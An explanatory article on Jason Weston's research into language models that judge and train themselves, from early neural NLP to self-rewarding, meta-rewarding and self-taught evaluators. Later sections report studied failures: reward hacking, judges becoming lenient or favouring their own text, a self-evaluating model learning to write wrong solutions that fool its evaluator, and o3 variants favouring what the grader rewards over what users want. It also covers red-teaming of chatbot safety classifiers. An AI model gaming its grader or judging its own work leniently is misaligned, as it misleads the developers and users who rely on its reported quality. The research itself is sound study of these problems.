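# Jason Weston on language models that judge and train themselves

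## Who is Jason Weston, and what led to models that judge themselves?

Jason Weston is a machine-learning researcher at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab, and a visiting research professor at New York University. He has worked on neural networks for language since the mid-2000s. In the 2020s he became known for research on language models that score their own answers and then train on the scores. With this method, people no longer have to judge every answer used in training. The risk is that a model that grades badly will learn from its bad grades. In December 2025 Weston and Jakob Foerster, a colleague at FAIR, argued for what they call co-improvement, in which AI and people do AI research together.

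Weston completed his PhD in machine learning in 2000, at Royal Holloway, University of London, and at AT&T Research in New Jersey. His advisers were Alex Gammerman, Volodya Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik, according to Princeton University's talk announcement, *Putting together the threads of conversational AI*. Vapnik had co-invented the support vector machine, then a leading method for classifying data. After short stays at Biowulf Technologies and the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, Weston worked at NEC Labs in Princeton from 2003 to 2009 and at Google in New York from 2009 to 2014, then joined Facebook, now Meta. Meta's staff profile, *Jason Weston*, lists the New York University post, as does Columbia University's *Machine Learning and AI Seminar Series* (2025), which announced his talk that December. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, July 2026), a paper on AI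 agents that build training data, still lists him at FAIR.

### One network, then a memory

At NEC, Weston shared an office with Ronan Collobert. In an interview with Facebook (2018), they recalled that they had long dreamed of talking to their computers but had no experience in language processing. Most language software at the time ran as a chain of programs. One tagged parts of speech, another grouped words into phrases, and a third worked out who did what to whom. Experts designed the inputs by hand, and mistakes early in the chain caused errors in later steps. Collobert and Weston (2008), in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, trained one neural network design on six language tasks together. The tasks shared a table that turned each word into a vector (a list of numbers), so training on one task could improve the vectors the others used.

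One of the six tasks needed no human labels. Collobert and Weston took short windows of text from Wikipedia, made a spoiled copy of each by swapping the middle word for a random one, and trained the network to score the real window higher. For a real window $s$ and a spoiled copy $s^w$, the quantity to minimise was

$$\max(0,\; 1 - f(s) + f(s^w)),$$

where $f$ is the network's score. The loss falls to zero once the real text leads by at least one point. Learning from a better text set against a worse one recurs in much of what Weston did later. The paper also has a passing remark that reads well in hindsight. Some earlier systems had enlarged their training sets with labels they predicted for themselves, and Collobert and Weston noted that this can bring large gains but that the predictions are noisy.

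Other researchers received the work coolly. An earlier paper of theirs, presented to computational linguists in 2007, drew 68 citations in ten years, and a fuller follow-up took two years to get published. The two men blamed this partly on their own poor choice of metric, but more on researchers who had invested years in hand-designed features. By 2018 neural networks had been widely accepted, and the International Conference on Machine Learning gave the 2008 paper its Test of Time Award. Sebastian Ruder's *A Review of the Neural History of Natural Language Processing* credits it with spearheading pretrained word vectors, years before most of the field adopted them. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a single model both answer and judge, and cited the 2008 paper for the principle that tasks learned together can help each other.

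At Facebook, Weston turned to what a network can look up. Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014), in *Memory Networks*, joined a network to a long-term memory that it can read and write, and investigated the design on question answering. In a later version the network turns the question into a vector $q$ and every stored sentence into a vector $m_i$, and then computes

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(q^\top m_i), \qquad o = \sum_i p_i\, m_i.$$

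The weights $p_i$ add up to one and are largest for the sentences that best match the question, so $o$ is a blend made up mostly of relevant memories. The network combines $o$ with $q$ and can search again, using one fact to find the next.

### Learning from what people say back

Memory networks learned from answer keys, which Weston thought was a poor model of how people learn to talk. When people speak, the replies they get carry information. In his solo paper *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) asked whether a machine could learn from such replies. He took two sets of questions, one about short stories from a simulated world and one about films, and made ten versions of each, varying how a teacher responds to a student. In one version, the teacher only says whether an answer is right or wrong. In others, the teacher gives the correct answer, offers a hint ("they are downstairs"),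 or points to a fact the student missed. Some versions add a reward, a separate signal of approval like a nod, while one omits the reward and keeps only the teacher's words.

The simplest way to use rewards is to copy only the answers that earned one. This wastes most of the data when the student is weak. Weston's story datasets had 1,000 training questions each, and in the hardest setting the student answered 1% of them correctly, leaving about ten examples to learn from.

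His alternative, forward prediction, uses all thousand. The network receives the story, the question and the student's answer, and has to predict the teacher's next remark. Weston replaced the output layer of a memory network with one more round of attention, this time over the candidate answers, with a learned marker added to the one the student chose. Suppose the student says that Mary is in the bedroom and the teacher replies that she is in the kitchen. To predict this reply reliably, the network must infer from the story where Mary is. Because the added round scores candidates exactly as the old output layer did, the trained network can answer questions itself. Weston found that, in at least some conditions, it could learn to answer correctly from the teacher's words alone, with no reward.

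That result is striking given how limited the teacher was. Its positive feedback came from six templates and its negative feedback from another six, and the datasets stayed fixed while the learner changed. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), a follow-up with Weston among its authors, criticized both the templates and the fixed datasets. It let the learner train online, on the consequences of its own answers, and hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to write questions and feedback in their own words. Forward prediction still worked under certain conditions. *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016) studied when it helps the learner to ask the teacher a question.

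By 2019 the idea had reached deployed chatbots. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment: Feed Yourself, Chatbot!*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues trained a bot that estimates how satisfied its partner is. While the estimate stays high, the partner's messages become new examples for the bot to imitate. When the estimate drops, the bot asks what it should have said and stores the reply as a training example. The bot's estimate of its own performance already determined what went into its training set, although the examples still came from people.

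### What the public did to the chatbots

Replies from the public are only worth learning from if users mean well, and a bot that imitates its users can pick up abuse. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues built a classifier to flag offensive messages, then paid crowdworkers to try to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier would pass. The team retrained the classifier on these messages and repeated the process. The messages that got through contained less swearing than ordinary offensive text and relied more on figurative language and implied meanings, which a classifier trained on crude insults is worst at detecting.

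In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021), Xu, Ju and colleagues had workers attack the chatbot itself. The workers held whole conversations with it and tried to draw it into saying something unsafe, and the researchers then used the labelled conversations to train safer systems. Both projects paid for safety data from people who worked hard at finding faults, which is not the job of ordinary users.

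In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3 on the web for adults in the United States. It ran on a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), could search the internet, and kept a memory of earlier conversation. Users could give a reply a thumbs up or down and say why. Within days journalists had published exchanges in which the bot claimed that Donald Trump was still president and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Meta answered that users had flagged 0.11% of the bot's replies as inappropriate. That figure is hard to interpret because it depends on whether users bothered to flag replies and did so honestly.

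Weston and his colleagues had expected this kind of trouble, and around the time of the release they published work on both parts of the problem. Ju, Xu and colleagues studied dishonest feedback in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial and non-adversarial case* (2022). They simulated crowds that mixed sincere users with trolls who label toxic messages as fine and harmless ones as toxic, and compared ways of cleaning the data. Judging each user worked better than judging each label alone. One strange label may be a mistake, but a user whose labels disagree with everyone else's across many examples is probably a troll, and the system can discount all of that user's labels. Later tests on conversations from a deployed bot gave similar results.

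Another problem was missing feedback, since most users who receive a bad reply just carry on or leave. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) trained one model on the few thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings they had to predict the missing ones. A second model learned from users' written comments to rewrite bad replies as better ones. Training on the rewritten replies improved the chatbot. With each of these steps, models supplied a larger share of the feedback.

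### Training on what not to say

A thumbs-down is hard to train a language model on. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Standard training raises the probability of whatever token a human writer used, so it can't use an example of bad text except by leaving it out.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues supplied one in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019). For a token $c$ that the model should avoid in a given context, they added the loss

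$$-\log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid \text{context})\bigr).$$

If the model gives the unwanted token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 2.3; at 0.01 it is about 0.01. Training therefore corrects the model strongly only when it gives an unwanted token a high probability. The loss was first used to reduce repetition in language models' output, so the unwanted tokens were mostly ones that had already appeared. Later work used the same loss to discourage chatbots from contradicting what they said earlier.

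Unlikelihood training pushes a token down without any say in what comes up in its place, and the replacement may be just as bad. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues addressed this in *The CRINGE Loss* (2022). At each position in a bad example, they draw an alternative token from among the model's own top predictions and train the model to score it above the bad one:

$$-\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + e^{s^-}},$$

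where $s^-$ is the model's raw score for the bad token and $s^+$ its score for the alternative. The alternative is a guess, since nobody has checked it, but it is at least something the model considers plausible at that point. The method then repeats. The newly trained model writes fresh text, a classifier sorts it into good and bad, and the next round of training uses both piles. On tests of safety, self-contradiction and general conversation this beat several established methods. The repetition is worth noticing, because each round goes after the mistakes that the current model makes, and a dataset collected once cannot do that.

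### From human preferences to Iterative DPO

While Weston's group was working on chatbots, much of the field had settled on a different kind of feedback, based on comparing answers. A language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions with good answers. To improve it further, they collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. People find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one.

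Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the pairs in two stages. The first stage trains a separate reward model, which gives a score $r(x,y)$ to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training fits the scores so that the probability that people prefer the better answer $y_w$ to the worse answer $y_l$ equals $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. In the second stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also add a penalty, with strength $\beta$, that keeps the language model close to where it started. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards odd text that happens to score well, which researchers call reward hacking.

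Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The second stage of RLHF has a known ideal solution, and one can rearrange its formula to express the reward through the language model's own probabilities. The reward of an answer is then $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt that term cancels. What remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

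$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log R(y_w) - \log R(y_l)]\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad R(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model in training gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. The ratio $R(y)$ measures how much training has raised the probability of an answer. The loss falls as the better answer's ratio increases its lead over the worse one's. $\sigma$ converts that lead into a probability that the model ranks the pair correctly, and the logarithm makes the loss largest for confident errors. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all pairs in the data.

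At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, doubling the probability of the better answer and halving that of the worse one lowers the loss only to about 0.63, so training keeps pushing the model well beyond that point. With a larger $\beta$, the loss would flatten out after a smaller change. The loss depends only on the gap between the answers, so it can fall even when both become less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls faster.

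Plain DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. As the model improves, these pairs become less useful because they compare answers the model might no longer write. Weston's group already had a method that repeated training in rounds, and Xu, Lee and colleagues combined it with preference pairs in *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (2023). They adapted the CRINGE loss to pairs by gradually reducing the training signal once the model prefers the better answer by a comfortable margin. In each round, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest and lowest scorers form a new pair. Training on the new pairs produces the next model. The same procedure with the DPO loss is called Iterative DPO. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences, Pairwise CRINGE did better than both DPO and the standard reinforcement-learning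 method, and repeated rounds also improved DPO.

As Yuan and colleagues point out, Xu and colleagues used a fixed, external reward model in this loop. The model that wrote the answers improved each round, but the reward model's scores still depended only on the human comparisons it was originally trained on.

### A model that grades its own training examples

Instead of using a purpose-built reward model as a judge, developers can prompt a large language model (LLM) to compare two answers or score one, usually after writing out its reasons. This technique, called LLM-as-a-judge, spread quickly in 2023 after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences about as often as people agreed with each other. Most users had a strong model grade a weaker one.

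In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), Li, Yu, Weston and colleagues had a model grade material for its own training. They started with seed data of 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers. The web is full of text, such as a guide to pruning roses, that would be a good answer to an instruction nobody wrote down. So they used the seed data to train a model to produce the instruction from the answer, and ran it over about 500,000 passages of web text.

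Many of the resulting pairs were poor, either because the instruction missed the point of the passage or because the passage was an advertisement. A model fine-tuned on the seed data therefore rated each pair on a five-point scale, and the team added only the top-rated ones to the training set. The resulting model was a better grader, so the team had it rate the whole collection again and trained once more on the pairs it selected. The 65-billion-parameter version of the final model, called Humpback, beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 84% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, a higher win rate than other models built on the same base that had not learned from a stronger model's output.

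Most of the improvement came from the grading. When the team skipped it and trained on the unsorted pairs, adding more pairs didn't help. A model trained on a few thousand human examples could evidently tell good training data from bad well enough to improve by training on what it selected. But Humpback graded text that people had written, and it used low grades only to discard pairs, so it never learned from the grades which of its own answers to avoid.

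## What happens when a model trains on its own scores?

In January 2024, Yuan, Weston and colleagues went further than Humpback by having one model write answers, score them, and train on the best and worst. Earlier loops had used a fixed reward model, but the researchers hoped this model's judging would improve along with its answers. Each round would then use more accurate scores than the last, and human judgment would no longer limit the model's performance.

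### The self-rewarding loop

The team started with Llama 2 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters. They first trained it on data from Open Assistant, a public collection of prompts with answers that people had written and ranked. They used 3,200 top-ranked answers to teach the model to follow instructions and another 1,630 examples to teach it to judge answers. Because Open Assistant has rankings but no written judgments, the team had a model trained on the 3,200 answers write justifications and scores, and kept only those that matched the order of the human rankings.

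The scoring rubric awards up to five points, one each for relevance, covering a substantial part of the question, usefulness, a clear and well-organised reply, and expert quality. The model writes a short justification before giving the total. With this additive rubric, the model trained on the 3,200 answers agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. The same model agreed on 26.6% with Humpback's rubric, which also ran from one to five but described each grade separately.

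In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times. The team averaged the scores, paired the best answer with the worst, and discarded the pair if their scores tied. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO to produce the next model. M1 was trained on the seed data alone, M2 on 3,964 pairs that M1 scored, and M3 on 6,942 pairs that M2 scored. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's.

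| Model | Win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before judge training | – | 65.1% | – |
| M1 | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 characters |
| M2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 characters |
| M3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 characters |

M3 finished ahead of Claude 2 and one of the 2023 versions of GPT-4. The model's agreement with people when judging responses rose by 16.6 points in all, but 13.6 of those came from the human-ranked seed data, before self-rewarding began. The two rounds of self-rewarding added the other three points, even though the model saw no new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suspect that a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following the instruction to grade.

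The team also tried the loop without the judging examples. The model often ignored the scoring format, and when it followed the format, it gave most answers a 4. This left only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. The models still improved, but they stayed far behind those trained with the judging examples. The low-scoring answers also mattered. When the team instead added 11,254 answers that had scored a perfect 5 as further examples to imitate, the model did no better than the baseline.

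### What the win rates leave open

Answers more than doubled in length between M1 and M3, and AI judges are known to favour long answers. Part of the rise in win rate may therefore reflect length, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, but their figures don't show how much. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, the score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose only from 3.83 to 4.17. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, the share answered correctly fell from 60.3% for M1 to 57.7% for M3. The team concluded that the method mostly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

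The researchers checked the results themselves, comparing answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written which, and their judgments followed the same trend as GPT-4's. The loop was also less self-contained than its name suggests, because a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote the new prompts, and Meta had tuned that model on more than a million human annotations. The team also used Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and decide when to stop each round of training. They ran no safety evaluation, tried only three iterations in a single setting, and expected the improvement to level off in practice.

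### A judge for the judgments

Self-rewarding trains a model to answer better but doesn't directly train it to judge better. If its judging stops improving, its answers will soon become too good for the judge to tell apart, or the model will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (July 2024), also co-written by Weston and Yuan, tried to fix this by adding a third role. The model is the actor that writes answers, the judge that scores them, and a meta-judge that reads two judgments of the same answer and decides which applied the rubric more accurately.

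The team used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and first trained it on the judging examples from the earlier project. Training then ran for four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged every answer eleven times. To train the judge, the team picked the answer whose scores varied most, where the judge was least certain, and had the meta-judge compare the judgments of that answer in pairs.

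Position bias complicates such comparisons, so the meta-judge saw every pair in both orders, and a win from the favoured position counted for less. If the judgment shown first won 60% of the time overall, a win from first place counted 0.4 and a win from second place 0.6. The team then gave each judgment an Elo score, as in chess ratings, by fitting

$$P(j^m \text{ beats } j^n) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n}},$$

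where $\varepsilon_m$ is the score of judgment $j^m$. Equal scores mean an even contest, and a lead of one point means winning about 73% of the time. It is the same formula that RLHF fits to human preferences. The judgments with the highest and lowest Elo scores became a preference pair, and DPO trained on these pairs alongside the usual pairs of answers.

The other addition was length control. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the best and worst scores among the answers to a prompt. A number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 sets how close two scores must be to count as equally good:

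$$\text{top tier: } s \ge (1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min}, \qquad \text{bottom tier: } s \le (1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}.$$

The shortest answer in the top tier becomes the preferred one, and the longest in the bottom tier becomes the rejected one. Suppose $\rho = 0.4$ and four answers score 4.8 (2,400 characters), 4.5 (1,500), 4.0 (1,900) and 3.8 (1,200). Choosing by score alone would train the model to prefer the first answer to the last, which is half as long. With length control, the top tier starts at 4.4 and holds the first two answers, and the bottom tier ends at 4.2 and holds the last two. The model therefore learns to prefer the second answer, the shorter of the top two, to the third, the longer of the bottom two. This narrows the score gap from 1.0 to 0.5, which increases the risk that the judge has ranked the pair incorrectly.

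The team set $\rho$ by hand, from 0 in the first round (with a cap on the length of preferred answers) up to 0.4 in the fourth. This kept answers at around 2,000 characters. The main result uses AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which statistically corrects for the advantage of long answers. It rose from 22.9% for the starting model to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5%, so the meta-judge accounts for about 4 of the 16.5 points gained.

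Even those four are uncertain. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, the full method scored 29.1% and the version without a meta-judge scored 27.3%. Their 95% intervals, 26.8 to 31.2 and 25.3 to 29.5, overlap too much to show that the meta-judge helped. Both versions clearly beat the starting model's 20.6%.

### How the meta-judge broke down

When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge picked the one that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Its position bias also grew. When the scores were equal, it picked the judgment shown first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second.

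With a meta-judge like that, training the judge mostly rewards it for giving high scores. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tracked the judge's scores on answers from the original, untrained Llama model, and the average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds. Because the same model wrote the answers each time, the rise came from more lenient grading. When most scores are near 5, the judge has little room to separate a good answer from a slightly better one. The judge also began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric allows only whole points, and these fractional scores helped it separate close answers a little better.

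The judge's agreement with human rankings was 63.2% before the first round, then 57.7%, 66.6%, 63.4% and 63.0% over the four rounds, ending about where it started. The team thinks the judge had probably adapted to text written by models, while the test used answers written by people. Agreement with GPT-4 on model-written answers held up better, though on one of the two tests the version without a meta-judge ended almost level, at 64.4% against 64.5%. The team stopped training the judge after two rounds and used the last two to train only the answers.

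I'd expect any further layer to have the same weakness, since a meta-meta-judge would be the same model again.

### What other groups found

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey from July 2026, describes self-rewarding as a landmark because it was the first widely noted training loop that was truly recursive, and because it was the origin of the characteristic failure of such loops.

Controlling for answer length removed nearly all of the apparent improvement in one independent rerun of self-rewarding. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, applied the ordinary method to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. Over three rounds its raw win rate rose from 16% to 28%, much like the original result, but its answers also grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. Its length-controlled win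 rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell to 24.8% and 24.0%.

Zhou and colleagues also found that a model's judgements can contradict each other. DPO expresses reward through a model's own probabilities, so every model trained with it has a second, implicit judge. The team compared this implicit reward with the verdicts the model gave when prompted to judge. In a self-rewarded Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on about half of all pairs, the rate expected by chance. They disagreed nearly as often on pairs the model had just trained on, which means that the current judge's verdicts conflicted with the previous judge's labels. This is more likely to reflect a weak judge than an improved one, because on a separate benchmark the prompted judge picked the right answer only about 50% of the time, or 60% in the Instruct version. When the team trained only on pairs where both judges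 agreed, penalised disagreement and corrected for length, the Instruct model's length-controlled win rate reached 35%.

A 7-billion-parameter model is a hard test for a method first shown on one ten times larger, but in mathematics a larger model didn't make the method work better. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran standard self-rewarding on two mathematics models and averaged their accuracy over six benchmarks. From M1 to M4, the 7-billion model went from 51.9% to 53.1% and the 72-billion model from 57.1% to 55.8%. The larger model's drop is safer to read as no progress than as a decline, because it comes from about three questions on two small competition sets.

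The scoring itself may be at fault. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.32 when it scored entire solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for a single step. Their version of self-rewarding compares steps, and it raised the larger model from 55.9% to 60.6%, though it needed OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, to help write the first judging examples.

### Does a model favour its own text?

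A model acting as a judge may also favour its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose between summaries of news articles. All three favoured their own summaries over those by other models and by people. When training changed how well a model recognised its own writing, the strength of its preference changed in the same direction, which suggests but doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

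A model's bias toward its own text may matter less for self-rewarding than people fear, because the loop compares the model's answers with each other, so a uniform bonus cancels out. The original method also scores answers one at a time, and Panickssery and colleagues found that Llama 2 gave similar scores to text from all sources in that format. Uneven leniency would do more damage, because a model that overlooks its own typical mistakes will score a flawed answer as high as a sound one.

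*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides evidence of that kind of leniency, using requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas". When an answer failed a requirement, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it themselves. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that, in medicine, every judge tested ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' names barely helped.

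*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) argues that much of capable models' preference for their own answers is justified, because those answers are better. The harmful part appears mainly on questions the judge gets wrong, but a self-trained model most needs correcting on those questions. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduces this harmful preference.

### Confidence without correctness

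In 2026 self-rewarding acquired a mathematical guarantee, or seemed to. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated rounds can overcome a poor start. Their proof has no rubric and no written judgment. The reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ in round $t$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x).$$

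The theorem concerns how often, after $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each, the model still gives its own favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Up to logarithmic factors, the share of such prompts is at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\bigl(1+\sqrt{nc}\bigr)^{-(T-1)/2}\right).$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is large if the starting model gives its most likely answers low probability, $c$ is the lowest probability given to a most likely answer at any point, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a most likely answer and the runner-up. The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with each round, so low initial confidence soon stops mattering.

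The bound depends only on the model's own probabilities, not on whether an answer is right or whether people like it. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4. With a penalty strength of 1, the ideal update squares both numbers and rescales them to add up to one. Over three updates, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96, and this counts as success under the theorem. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". A rubric judge can give a low score to the answer the model was most likely to write. The proof doesn't cover that case, so it doesn't explain the results of Yuan and colleagues.

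Other researchers call the same process model collapse. A common way to train without answer keys is to have the model solve a problem many times and reward whichever answer comes up most. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct, and uses the term for that result. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that consensus offers "no independent guarantee of correctness". In experiments, *Co-rewarding* (2025) found large drops on four mathematics benchmarks after collapse, both when the model was rewarded for majority answers and when it was rewarded for either of two measures of its confidence. With majority voting, the model learned to give the same wrong final answer every time, though its reasoning stayed largely orderly.

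A bonus for rare answers can keep a model from settling on a single answer. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a fixed bonus works if developers add it before a widely used training algorithm rescales the rewards, but not if they add it afterwards.

These experiments reward agreement or confidence, so they are only indirect evidence about a model that grades with a rubric. Written evaluation can also fail. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes models that trained directly on their own verification signal and began to insert stray non-English tokens into stories. Using a separate grader carries a related risk. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that as reinforcement learning continued, versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training increasingly favored what they believed the grader rewarded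 over what users or developers wanted.

The closest parallel to self-rewarding is in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), where a model's reward depends on how an evaluator answers questions about its solutions. In one experiment the model evaluated itself, and the researchers kept training long after accuracy had stopped improving. Accuracy then fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes". Stopping early avoids this drop, but the evaluator can still be fooled. Giving the evaluator the true answer for just 1% of the prompts prevented the drop in accuracy.

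## What can make a model's checks of its own work more reliable?

The true answers in that experiment helped because the model being trained could not influence them. A check that uses only what produced the answer tends to repeat the answer's mistakes. Weston and his co-authors have tried several ways of giving the check better information, from asking the model the same question in a different way to using an answer key or a stronger model.

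### Asking again without the draft

The first of these methods appeared in September 2023, four months before self-rewarding, and does not change the model's weights. It targets hallucination, the tendency of language models to make false claims that sound plausible. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model write a draft, list questions that would test its facts, answer them, and revise the draft.

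In one example, a model asked for politicians born in New York City lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. It then writes and answers a question about where each was born, giving Chicago, Queens and Boston, and drops Clinton and Bloomberg from the revised list. The model could give the correct birthplaces but hadn't used them when writing the first list. Larger tests of Llama 65B, an early Meta model, showed the same problem. When asked to list people of a given profession born in a given city, it gave names that were right only about 17% of the time. When asked about each name separately, it answered about 70% of the questions correctly.

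Checks are more reliable when the model answers them without seeing its draft, because language models tend to repeat what is in their prompt, including the draft's mistakes. On the city questions, checking with the draft in view raised the share of correct names from 17% to 29%, and hiding the draft raised it to 36%. Open checking questions also worked better than yes/no ones, apparently because the model tends to agree with whatever a yes/no question suggests.

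Most of the improvement came from deleting names. The average list went from 2.95 wrong names to 0.68, but correct names also fell from 0.59 to 0.38. The paper calls this loss relatively small, although it is more than a third of the correct names. Results were better for biographies, where the share of facts that an automatic fact-checker supported rose from 55.9% to 63.7% when the model answered each question in its own prompt, and to 71.4% when it also had to state whether each answer contradicted the draft. The biographies shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3, but the number of supported facts stayed at roughly nine. PerplexityAI, which could look things up, scored 61.6% but did better than the model on very rare facts.

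Hiding the draft does not fill gaps in the model's knowledge. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that in specialised fields such as engineering, a model that checks itself without outside data may confirm a wrong answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues had already noted this limit and suggested adding a search engine to the checking step.

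### Pairs with a known winner

Training a better judge requires examples of correct judgments, which usually come from people. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, created such examples without human labels. They took 20,582 reasoning prompts that people had typed to a chatbot and had Mixtral, another company's language model, answer each one. Mixtral then wrote a similar but different instruction and a good answer to it. For example, if the original prompt asks how long the drive from Paris to Rome takes and the altered one asks about the flight, a fluent, accurate answer about the flight is a bad answer to the original. The team therefore knew which answer was better before any judge had read the pair.

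The judge in training wrote up to 15 judgments of each pair of answers. The team kept one judgment that picked the right answer, or discarded the pair if none did. They then fine-tuned the original model on the kept judgments, and the new judge wrote the judgments for the next round. Each pair has exactly one right verdict, so a judge can't do better by becoming more generous, as the judge trained by the meta-judge did.

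Over five rounds of training on constructed pairs, Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs in which a judge picks the better answer. Training the same model as a judge on HelpSteer2, a set of 10,000 human annotations, gave 85.6%, but an ordinary reward model built from the same human data reached 88.8%. Constructed pairs can therefore match human labels on this test, but these results don't show that they are better. Of the 12.9 points gained, 8.5 came in the first round, when Mixtral wrote the judgments, and 4.4 came from the four rounds in which Llama trained on its own judgments.

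The improvement was also uneven. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the judge improved only from 78.5% to 81.0%, even though all its training prompts were reasoning prompts. The judge trained on human labels reached 86.7%. One likely reason is that the bad answers in the self-trained judge's data were answers to a different question, which is a different kind of fault from a mistake in one step of the reasoning. On MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human verdicts, the judge rose from 77.8% to 78.9%.

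*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers both kinds of fault. Its 22,000 training pairs consist of 17,000 with altered instructions and 5,000 from mathematics, where the worse answer reaches a wrong result. The model reasons about each pair several times, and each correct verdict scores one point. Training then makes reasoning that scored above the average for that pair more likely, rather than having the model imitate selected judgments.

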